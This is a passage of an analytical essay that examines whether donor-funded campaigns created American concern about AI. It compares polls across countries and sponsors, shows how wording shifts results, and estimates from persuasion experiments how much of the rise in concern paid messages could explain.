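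Differences in AI use don't explain the differences between countries either. Within countries, frequent users tend to like AI. But YouGov found that weekly personal use was about as common in the United States (37%) as in Italy (35%), which is equally concerned. Of the countries YouGov lists, weekly use was most common in the Netherlands (43%), where people see few benefits and Gallup found a lot of worry. Gallup calls this combination the "Paradox of the Worried West", as Gault reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026). Diego-Rosell told Gault that the survey can't show whether using AI makes people trust it or trusting it makes them use it.

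Negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in Egypt and Palestine too, so Diego-Rosell's view that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon" is probably too strong. He suggested that people already living with stress and worry may carry those feelings over to AI, and the same could be true of Americans.

### Does fear travel in English?

Nervousness about AI has been more common in English-speaking countries than in Germany or France. In 2021, 52% of Americans, 51% of Australians, 50% of Britons and 49% of Canadians told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous, compared with 37% of Germans and 32% of French people. Capstick found the same English-speaking cluster, plus New Zealand, in the 2024 data.

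English-language campaigns, newspapers and films cross borders at almost no cost, which could help the argument of people who say the alarm is manufactured. If Australians and Canadians pick up their fears from American media, their high level of concern doesn't show what people would think without the campaigns. The same is true, to a smaller extent, of Italians and Brazilians who watch dubbed Hollywood films or read translated reports about the extinction statement.

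But the cluster had formed by 2021, so the later campaigns can't have caused it. If English-language media did, the likelier sources are ordinary news and decades of science fiction. The cluster may also come partly from the word "nervous", which could sound milder in English than its translations do. In India (53%) and South Africa (52%), where English is widely used, people were as nervous as Americans, although they were much more likely to see benefits in AI. Saudis (51%) and Spaniards (48%) don't fit the pattern, so language is at best part of the explanation.

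The French were less nervous about AI than Americans but also less convinced of its benefits. So people can be negative about AI in at least two ways. Nervousness was more common in the English-speaking countries, while doubt that the technology is worth having was just as common in much of Western Europe. A campaign about catastrophe would probably spread nervousness more than doubt, but Sacks's figures measure something closer to doubt.

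None of these country figures measures fear of human extinction. The campaigns could have made Americans and Britons unusually afraid of extinction while leaving them about as uneasy about AI in general as Italians are. Ruling that out would require a survey that asks about extinction in the same words in many countries, preferably more than once.

### Most disagreement is inside countries

Bautista and colleagues analyzed answers from about 42,000 adults on jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. They found that only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. That 5% to 7% includes the effects of all differences between countries, such as donors' spending, national income, trust in government and language.

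The 6% share is less decisive than it sounds, because in the type of statistical model they used, it is compatible with large national differences. If 60% of people in a typical country worry about jobs, a 6% share implies that about 19 in 20 countries would fall between 38% and 79%. The actual range is similar, from 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines. Differences this large could easily include the effect of a campaign that moved opinion by several points in one country.

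The calculation also can't detect influences that reached every country equally. If the 2023 open letters had frightened people everywhere by the same amount, worry would have risen without widening the differences between countries. Such an influence is less likely to account for most of the worry, because in 2021, before the letters, an average of 39% across the 28 countries already said AI products made them nervous.

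## Do polls paid for by advocacy groups exaggerate concern?

Some of the most alarming figures about public opinion come from groups that want AI regulated, and one of the busiest is the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). AIPI's *New Polling* (2026) gives its purpose as educating policymakers and the public about the need for oversight to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence". When AIPI launched in August 2023, it announced that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 83% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, according to Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023).

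YouGov did the interviews for that poll, and AIPI now publishes its questionnaires, so fabrication isn't a serious worry. But even an accurate poll can mislead if its sponsor influences the results through wording, choice of questions or selective release. This is called a sponsor effect. If only advocates' polls found much worry about AI, that would support the claim that campaigns created the worry.

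### How a sponsor can shift a result honestly

The alternatives a poll offers probably matter most. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 63% chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems over no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban over mandatory safety standards. A sponsor who asked only one of these questions could have announced that the public demands a ban or that it rejects one, depending on which it asked. AIPI published both results. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative included safety rules.

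Mentioning a cost has a similar effect. In a Politico poll cited by RealClearPolling, 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 to their monthly energy bill and to 12% if it would add $50. Each result is a fair answer to the question asked, but the sponsor chooses what cost the question mentions.

A poll's introductory text can also prime people to worry. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations" and might arrive within months or weeks of AI that matches human experts. They also read that its supporters expect enormous benefits, and then rated reasons for and against developing it. The description was alarming in places but not one-sided.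 Most people need some explanation before they can answer questions about superhuman AI, so their answers are partly reactions to that explanation.

People tend to agree with statements when their only options are to agree or disagree. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found that 84% of voters agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. That wording asserts the risk and combines two claims in one question. AIPI's two other statements of this kind got 82% and 86%. By contrast, support ran from 55% to 71% for several policies in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) where the pollster gave an argument on each side. The policies were different, so the format may not explain the whole gap of about 20 points. A "guaranteed off switch", for example, would probably be popular however the question was worded.

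People will even agree with arguments on opposite sides. University of Maryland researchers showed respondents arguments for and against requiring AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test. Between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing, and between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing. So at least a third must have been convinced by arguments on both sides (59 + 77 − 100 = 36). After reading them all, 79% still favoured the test.

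When a poll leaves out a "don't know" answer, people without an opinion are counted as supporters of something. In November 2025, TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, commissioned a poll that asked 1,978 registered voters whether they would prefer one national policy on AI development or 50 states each mandating their own, "even if neither is exactly right". TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports a result of 71% to 29%, with nobody undecided. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a few months later whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, a third of people were not sure.

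Question order also matters, and TechNet's poll gives some idea of how much. After asking about national policy, the pollster gave each respondent about a dozen more items, nearly all suggesting that conflicting state laws would hurt startups, security or competition with China. The pollster then repeated the original question, and support for a national policy rose four points to 75%. Because the same people answered twice, the rise is a reasonable measure of what the extra items added. It is surprisingly small, although voters had already read one statement praising a national standard before their first answer.

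Finally, a sponsor decides what to publicise. TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025) leads with the later figure of 75%. TechNet also lists as a key finding that 68% think state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. The poll question was about "national security standards", which few people would want a city council to set. Dropping the word "national" probably misrepresented opinion more than the dozen loaded items did.

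The Future of Life Institute's publicity is also selective. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says that only 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. That figure covers people who want companies to go "as quickly as possible" but leaves out those who are content with normal business processes. The full report gives the two groups' combined share as 17% for expert-level AI in one place and just under 10% in another.

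FLI also left the most popular item in its survey out of its highlights. Among respondents, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while at most 64% thought any single risk was a good reason not to. But FLI published all of these results in the full report.

### What happened when a funded pollster changed the wording

In April 2023, shortly after FLI's pause letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities (2023) wondered whether the wording had encouraged people to say yes. In one version, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter. In its own version, Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" had signed and briefly explained why others disagreed.

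It put this version to 2,444 American adults on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and adjusted the answers statistically to match the population. Support for a pause was 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. That support was seven to ten points lower than YouGov found, even though the pollster has ties to effective altruism and might have been expected to exaggerate concern.

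The neutral answer, the word "some" and the different group of respondents could each explain part of the gap. Mentioning the other side probably didn't cause it, since one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and 60% still supported the pause.

YouGov had found that 44% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction, but its question set no time limit. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, 22% said AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction, and 9% said so for the next ten years. When people had to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, which came last of the five named causes.

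Respondents might have been embarrassed to admit such a fear, so the pollster also asked them to guess how many Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. The small gap doesn't suggest that many people were hiding the fear, though respondents may be bad at guessing what others think.

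In the same survey, Rethink Priorities, which has ties to the donors, found a far more optimistic public than Monmouth, an independent pollster with no stake in AI policy. Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected the reverse, while Monmouth had found only 9% expecting more good in January. Differences in method may explain the gap. Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, Rethink Priorities offered more shades of opinion, and the two used different kinds of samples.

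On regulation, by contrast, Rethink Priorities found more support than Monmouth had, with 70% in favour of a federal agency for AI like the one for medicines, compared with 55%. The questions were nearly the same, but publicity about GPT-4 and the pause letter came between the two polls and may explain some of the increase.

### The same subjects in different words

The table compares these results with later polls, including some from September 2026, when public attention to AI was unusually high. The 2022 figure for regulation comes from a poll for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

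| Subject | Poll | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | YouGov, April 2023 | A pause on some AI research | 58–61% support |
| Pause | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same, with both sides' views | 51% support |
| Pause | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An "immediate pause" until safety is proven | 64% support |
| Pause | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% choose the ban |
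| Pause | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, or mandatory standards | 21% choose the ban |
| Pause | Politico, September 2026 | AI is advanced enough to justify a pause | 48% agree |
| Extinction | YouGov, April 2023 | AI causes extinction, no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | The same within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
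| Extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% include AI |
| Extinction | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Possible extinction as a reason not to develop superhuman AI | 66% a good reason |
| Extinction | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% concerned |
| Regulation | MITRE and Harris, November 2022 | AI should be regulated | 82% support |
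| Regulation | Monmouth, January 2023 | A federal agency like the one for medicines | 55% in favour |
| Regulation | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% support |
| Regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government safety testing, with both sides' arguments | 59% support |
| Regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little, too much or about the right amount | 68% too little |

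The advocates' headline figures for supporting a pause are about 15 points higher than Politico's. The true gap may be larger, because Politico asked after a week of dramatic warnings, which should have raised support. But the 21% figure also comes from an advocate. Quinnipiac University's four-option question, in which slowing down was more popular than stopping, helps explain the range. A large majority favours going slower, and many of them will accept a pause if the question offers no milder option.

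FLI's respondents rated each policy separately, and many supported several at once. 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64% an immediate pause, so at least 37% supported both. Regulating AI "like software" was also among the three most popular approaches, ahead of the pause. Someone arguing that Americans prefer familiar, moderate rules could have made that result the headline.

The extinction questions don't show a consistent sponsor effect. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University, which has no stake in the matter, and one of the lowest comes from Rethink Priorities. The answers depend mainly on whether the pollster asks about concern or likelihood. People can agree that something "could potentially" happen even if they think it very unlikely, and somebody who puts the chance at 2% could sensibly say they are concerned.

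FLI's 66% is harder to interpret. The chance that a technology might kill everyone seems an obvious reason not to build it, yet 23% called it a bad reason. Some may have misread the question, and others may have thought extinction was impossible. All six risks FLI listed for superhuman AI scored between 61% and 66%, so we can learn little from its announcement that extinction and "replacement" were among the top reasons not to develop advanced AI.

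On regulation, most of the advocates' results are close to those of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose question is among the fairest because it offers "too much", "too little" and "about the right amount", and mentions no particular danger. Annenberg's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found in the spring that even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little. Frightening questions therefore don't fully explain the demand for regulation.

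MITRE's high figure also shows that wording can have a large effect even in a poll that no advocacy group paid for. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll* asked whether people agreed that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection", a goal that is hard to oppose. Two months later, Monmouth described a specific federal agency in its question and found support 27 points lower.

### Polls from the other side

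Industry groups and their allies use the same methods, often with questions that mention China instead of bioweapons. Public First, a British polling firm, asked Americans in 2024 whether their country should stay at the frontier of AI or develop it responsibly, even if that let countries like China take the lead. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development. The director of the Center for Data Innovation, which had criticised "tech panics", wrote the report's foreword.

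AIPI offered a version of that choice two years later, mentioning foreign competitors but not suggesting that safety reviews would put them ahead. 19% wanted the government to focus on helping companies develop AI quickly, and 69% preferred a focus on safety review. Opinion changed somewhat between 2024 and 2026, but probably not enough to explain a gap that large.

The polls conflict most clearly on whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. TechNet announced 75% support for a single national policy. That same autumn, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that wants stronger protection for children, commissioned a YouGov poll asking voters whether Congress should use a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Voters opposed this by 57% to 19%, with 24% unsure.

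These results are compatible, because many people would like one national policy but don't want Congress to take away their state's powers before that policy exists. AIPI's June poll supports this reading. Half of voters wanted states to be free to regulate until Congress passes a law, 20% wanted states to set their own rules, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating. AIPI added the first two groups and reported that 70% want states to keep some authority. TechNet could just as fairly have added the first and third groups and reported that 66% would eventually accept national rules.

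Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* includes a loaded and a plainer question about a ten-year ban on state regulation. 81% agreed with the loaded version, which said that in "such fast-moving times" nobody should force states "to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". When the pollster asked about the ban in plainer terms, 59% opposed it. The 22-point difference is close to the gap between AIPI's slogans and its argued policy questions. Here too, the loaded wording enlarged a majority that already existed.

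A sponsor's position on a policy is a better guide to a poll's likely slant than whether the sponsor is a company or a charity, because AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic, which supports more oversight than most of its competitors, sponsored a Massachusetts poll on a bill that would require large AI developers to write safety frameworks. GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that 75% of voters supported the bill.

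Political parties also commission this kind of research. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, published a report on AI and the cost of living in early 2026. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours faster adoption of technology, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the poll asked people to choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. ITIF also says the report emphasised the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and buried a nearly even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%). Worst of all, according to ITIF, the pollster tested an advertisement claiming that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

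Testing an advertisement is normal in campaign research, but these are serious faults in a poll that claims to measure opinion. They are also reason to be cautious about the same firm's finding that AI became much more salient in September. But ITIF, which had a strong incentive to call the public's fears artificial, wrote that its criticisms did not mean "the underlying public anxieties about AI are manufactured".

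### Five surveys that no AI safety group paid for

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares recent surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, Annenberg and Ipsos, all of which recruited people at random. Roser left out polls based on opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. This rule excludes polls by AIPI and Rethink Priorities, but also those by YouGov.

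Every survey leaned negative, but the wording greatly affected how many people gave positive answers. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac University, whose March result Roser used, found that 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good. Annenberg found 39% negative and 18% positive, with 35% expecting equal effects. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

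Leaving out the middle answer seems to make concern look smaller here, though it is supposed to make it look larger. The negative shares in the Pew and Quinnipiac University polls are nearly the same, but the positive share is almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's, which had no middle answer. Among people who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's poll and 62% in Quinnipiac's. The questions differ in other ways, but many people who feel both hopeful and worried apparently choose the hopeful answer when they have to pick one.

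AIPI's June 2026 poll can be checked directly against this evidence, because it asked voters whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI less than two weeks before Pew did. AIPI put that question after 13 others about AI, several of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. If such questions frightened people, AIPI should have found much more concern than Pew. It found 56% concerned, four points more than Pew, which is within AIPI's margin of error. It also found 18% excited, twice as many as Pew, partly because Pew's middle answer was more attractive.

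AIPI's results match other polls less well by age. Concern in its poll rises from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found nearly the opposite that summer, with 47% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over expecting AI to harm the country. Pew also found young adults more concerned than people aged 50 to 64. Opt-in panels seem especially unreliable for young people, so AIPI may have understated their concern.

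### Which numbers to believe

The figures above 80% deserve the most skepticism. When a poll gives both sides of an argument, support for AI safety policies is usually between about 55% and 70%, so a figure of 84% or 86% may mean that people were agreeing with a slogan. AIPI's early figure of 83% for an accidental catastrophe is weak for a different reason, since it counts everyone who thinks one could happen. The industry's figure of 75% for a single national policy deserves similar skepticism, and it is not evidence that voters want to block state laws.

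Claims that two thirds of Americans want a pause also overstate support. About half want one when the question is reasonably neutral, and far fewer do when they can choose strict rules instead. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down another 64% figure from FLI's survey, the share who oppose developing superhuman AI under present conditions. 30% of respondents never want it developed, and 34% would accept it once someone has shown that it is safe. The article discloses that Transformer's publisher receives money from FLI.

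Pollsters without a stake in the issue have repeatedly found that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, and that majorities support more regulation and slower development. Advocacy funding is therefore no reason to discount these three findings. Dreksler and colleagues warn that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, but these findings have held across different framings, samples and dates.

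Concern about human survival is also real, although it is less pressing than polls make it sound. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" goes too far, because people can care about more than two issues. But a pollster who asks only about extinction will find a great deal of alarm among people who vote mostly on other issues.

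## How far can campaign messages move opinion about AI?

Researchers can test persuasion directly by showing a message to randomly chosen participants and comparing their answers with the other participants'. If campaigns created the public's fear of AI, their messages should change opinion by tens of points, and the change should last. The experiments on AI risk have mostly found smaller effects and did not check whether they lasted.

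### Headlines, articles and a lecture

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In three online studies between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi questioned 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, with a few lines of text each, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so they would all sound alike.

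The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third, which is 6% or 7% of the scale's range. People can come to think AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe without worrying about it more. After reading these headlines, participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

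The accusers need to explain a rise in concern on Pew's question about AI in daily life, so warnings about extinction would have to affect people's wider opinion of AI. The first study gives a hint of this, as the same headlines raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the third study the increase was only 0.12 points, which could be chance given how many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. They report no later follow-up.

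Longer texts may shift opinion more. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, these readers were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the first opinion had changed than if it hadn't, which is strong evidence of a change but doesn't show how large it was.

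The results were inconclusive on whether the reading changed participants' views about humans losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about this before and after the reading, which could have hidden a change. They also paid participants $16.50 and excluded anyone who failed a reading test, so the participants were far more attentive than someone scrolling past a video.

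The Existential Risk Observatory, a safety group, ran a similar test in which 500 American and Dutch participants each saw one of ten articles or videos. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, according to *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (Otto, 2023). Videos had a larger effect than articles. Much of the material was ordinary journalism, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning and a Vox explainer, so the results apply to press coverage as much as to campaign messages.

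The study had no control group. Everyone answered the same question before and after an obvious message, in one sitting, so some people may have raised their estimate because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasted, but cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, had much more time to make his case at a Harvard lecture in March 2026. He summarised the book's argument and then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience for most of an hour. Soares and Kestin report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of about 180 people answered surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or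 permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of them did not change their answer.

The average estimate rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject and fell by four among the ten self-described experts, though only two of those experts changed their estimates. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction and was already far more worried than the public, so the six-point rise is a poor guide to how the lecture would affect people who had no interest in attending.

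Campaigners' own message tests are less informative about how much messages change opinion. The Seismic Foundation's test, for example, ranked messages but did not measure whether any of them made people more worried.

Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people reacted to a script as they listened. Warnings from AI executives in the July script did not convince conservatives, so for August the researchers replaced them with an account of the cyberattack on Hugging Face. They describe the effect as "sizable". Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

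This result supports both sides of the argument. A real event persuaded people whom famous names had not, as we would expect if the alarm were organic. But most of these people learned about the event from a script designed to persuade them, so campaigns can add to alarm by publicising real events. Focus groups are too small to show how many people nationwide would react the same way.

Engagious also tested a script in favour of AI, which did badly. Participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. TechNet's 2025 poll is the closest thing to an industry test with numbers, and its one-sided items added only four points of support.

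### What election campaigns have learned

Political scientists have studied persuasion for much longer, with larger samples. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential election on 34,000 people. Each week, some people saw one or two campaign advertisements and others saw an advertisement for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though the change in voting intentions could be due to chance.

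A small average effect could hide a few very effective advertisements, or a large effect on one type of voter. Coppock and colleagues found little sign of either. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed a testing company's complete archive of 617 campaign advertisements and found small but meaningful differences in how well they worked.

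Those studies asked people their opinions soon after they watched an advertisement. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on real campaigns, including letters, phone calls and doorstep conversations. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect in general elections is zero. Taken literally, their average for contact in the last two months before the vote would mean that campaigns persuade about one voter in 800. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found only a small effect on vote share from online advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times.

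Campaign contact with voters seemed to work better at first when it came more than two months before an election. When researchers measured the result immediately, the average effect was about two points. In the few cases where they measured again later, the effect had disappeared.

More recent experiments found a similar decline. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), human persuaders moved people's opinions by 7.3 points in written conversations, and AI systems moved them by 12.9. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the AI effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the human effect to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

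### Why AI could be different

Campaigns on ballot measures are a better comparison for AI than a presidential race. Most voters have a party and can learn most of what they want to know about a candidate from the party label. No such label appears next to the choices on a ballot measure, and voters have had no such cue on AI for most of the period since 2023. Kalla and Broockman found that ballot measure campaigns moved votes by about 3.2 points on average, which is still far short of tens of points.

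People also know less about AI than about presidential candidates, so a message is more likely to contain something new to them. The reaction of the newcomers at Harvard fits this explanation. And until recently, few people were paying for opposing messages.

These advantages are shrinking. The president has called the fear a hoax, which gives Republicans a cue to dismiss it. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that Build American AI plans to spend millions of dollars there making the opposite case. Kalla and Broockman argue that persuasion fades when people hear competing arguments, so a campaign that worked in 2023 might fail in 2027.

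### A worked estimate

Pew's 14-point rise in concern between December 2022 and August 2023 amounts to about 36 million of the country's roughly 260 million adults. To see how much of this rise paid messages could explain, multiply three numbers:

people reached × share who change their minds × share of those changes that last

Videos have the best-documented audiences. The Frame fellows' posts, ControlAI's two sponsored videos and Drew Spartz's hit video add up to about 20 million views. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports another 5.8 million for the trailer of *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the danger of superhuman AI. Safety donors may not have paid for all of these, but counting every view as a different American adult gives a generous estimate of the campaigns' reach.

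FLI has not published how many people saw its advertisements in five states, so this guess is based on an industry group's costs. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, Build American AI paid $500,000 to $600,000 for 10 to 12 million views, or about five cents each. At that price, FLI's full $8 million would buy 160 million views, enough for each of the roughly 23 million adults in the five states to see the advertisements about seven times. Adding all of those adults to the video audience gives roughly 50 million people.

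For the share of people who change their minds, the low case uses the 0.7 points from presidential advertisements and the middle case uses the 3.2 points from ballot measures. The high case uses 9.7 points, which is how far a single message moved support for a policy in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages*. For the share of the effect that persists, the low case uses the human effect in the conversation experiments, of which about 5% remained, and the middle case uses the AI effect, of which about 14% remained. The high case uses Otto's figure of one half.

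| Case | People reached | Change their minds | Changes that last | Lasting change | Share of the 36 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26 million | 0.7% | 5% | 9,000 people | 0.03% |
| Middle | 50 million | 3.2% | 14% | 220,000 people | 0.6% |
| High | 50 million | 9.7% | 50% | 2.4 million people | 7% |
| High, reaching every adult | 260 million | 9.7% | 50% | 12.6 million people | 35% |

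Even in the high case, campaign messages account for only a fourteenth of the rise in concern. They would add just under one percentage point nationally, too little for an ordinary poll to distinguish from chance. The last row allows for any outreach missing from the audience figures and still leaves about two thirds of the rise unexplained.

Paid messages that reached 50 million people could not account for the whole rise. To do so, 36 million of those people would have had to become mainly concerned and stay that way. About 38% of Americans were already mainly concerned in December 2022, so only about 31 million of the 50 million were available to convert.

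If the messages reached every adult in the country and half of their effect lasted, they would have to move opinion by 28 points at first, almost three times the high figure. If only 14% of the effect lasted, they would have to change everyone's mind.

The estimate also overstates how much the campaigns could have contributed to the rise, because most of these audiences saw the messages in 2025 and 2026, long after it happened. Before August 2023, the main known payments were two grants to Kurzgesagt, worth $4.7 million in total. At five cents a view, that would buy 94 million views. If each view had come from a different American watching a film about AI risk, the high assumptions would give 4.6 million lasting changes of opinion, or an eighth of the rise. But the channel has a worldwide audience, and most of its films are about other subjects.

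Some of the inputs could be too low. Each experiment measured a brief exposure, and repeated warnings may affect people more, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. Viewers also talk to their friends, but in the high case, each person a message persuaded would have to persuade about 14 others to produce the full rise. Other inputs are probably too high, since many views last only a few seconds and people in an experiment have little choice but to pay attention.

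The comparison is rough because the experiments measured different things. A 9.7-point rise in average support for a policy doesn't mean that 9.7% of people changed sides. But that kind of error would have to be very large to close the gap.

### Money that works indirectly

The accusers have a good reply to this estimate. They can argue that donors rarely needed to pay for an audience, because news coverage could carry the message for free. Donors could pay to train a researcher whom reporters later called as an expert, fund a study that newspapers covered, or organise a statement by famous scientists that led the evening news. The public would trust these sources more than an advertisement, and the estimate would leave out everyone who heard the message this way.

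Most of the known money went to research and to people in elite institutions, not to publicity. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments test how individuals react to a headline but don't test how funding and expertise affect which subjects institutions pay attention to.

If this reply is right, the two tightest limits in the estimate no longer apply, because news coverage can reach nearly every adult and months of repetition could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. The estimate is therefore strong evidence that paid messages did not cause the 2023 rise, but it can't rule out that donors' money contributed in other ways.

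Donors are responsible only for the coverage that would not have existed without them. Suppose news about AI caused ten of the 14 points, and a fifth of that news depended on donors' money. Donors would then have caused two points, which fits the enlargement claim. They would account for all ten only if they were also responsible for the coverage of ChatGPT, the Bing conversation and Hinton's resignation.

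Nobody knows what share of news coverage of AI risk was influenced by donors. It may be modest, since existential risk made up only about 3.5% of the risks that *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* identified in news coverage. But that figure doesn't account for how prominently each risk was covered, and donors may also have influenced stories about other risks.

The simplest way to measure the indirect route would be to take a random sample of alarming articles from 2022 and 2023 and record who organised the events covered, who paid for the research cited and who employed the experts quoted. This would give an upper limit on the donors' share of such coverage, at least for links that leave a record, because a reporter who could not reach a donor-funded expert might have found another with the same opinion.

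Grant programmes offer a better test. Because the Tarbell Center scores applications for its reporting grants, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in most other respects, so if the winners later wrote more about catastrophe, the grant would probably be the reason. The same comparison would work for fellowships that place people in Congress or train safety researchers, if the organisations released their scores.

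Experiments could also test whether funded research changes what influential people think. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a suitable design, in which each AI expert was randomly assigned one of four passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Researchers could run a similar study with journalists and congressional staff, then ask them which stories or bills they thought worth pursuing.

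The most direct test would need a safety group's cooperation. The group would publish its reports in randomly chosen weeks, while researchers tracked news coverage and a pollster asked the same questions every week, including one about the country's most important problems. A single report would probably change national opinion too little for a poll to detect, but over a year or two researchers could compare the weeks with reports to the weeks without them.
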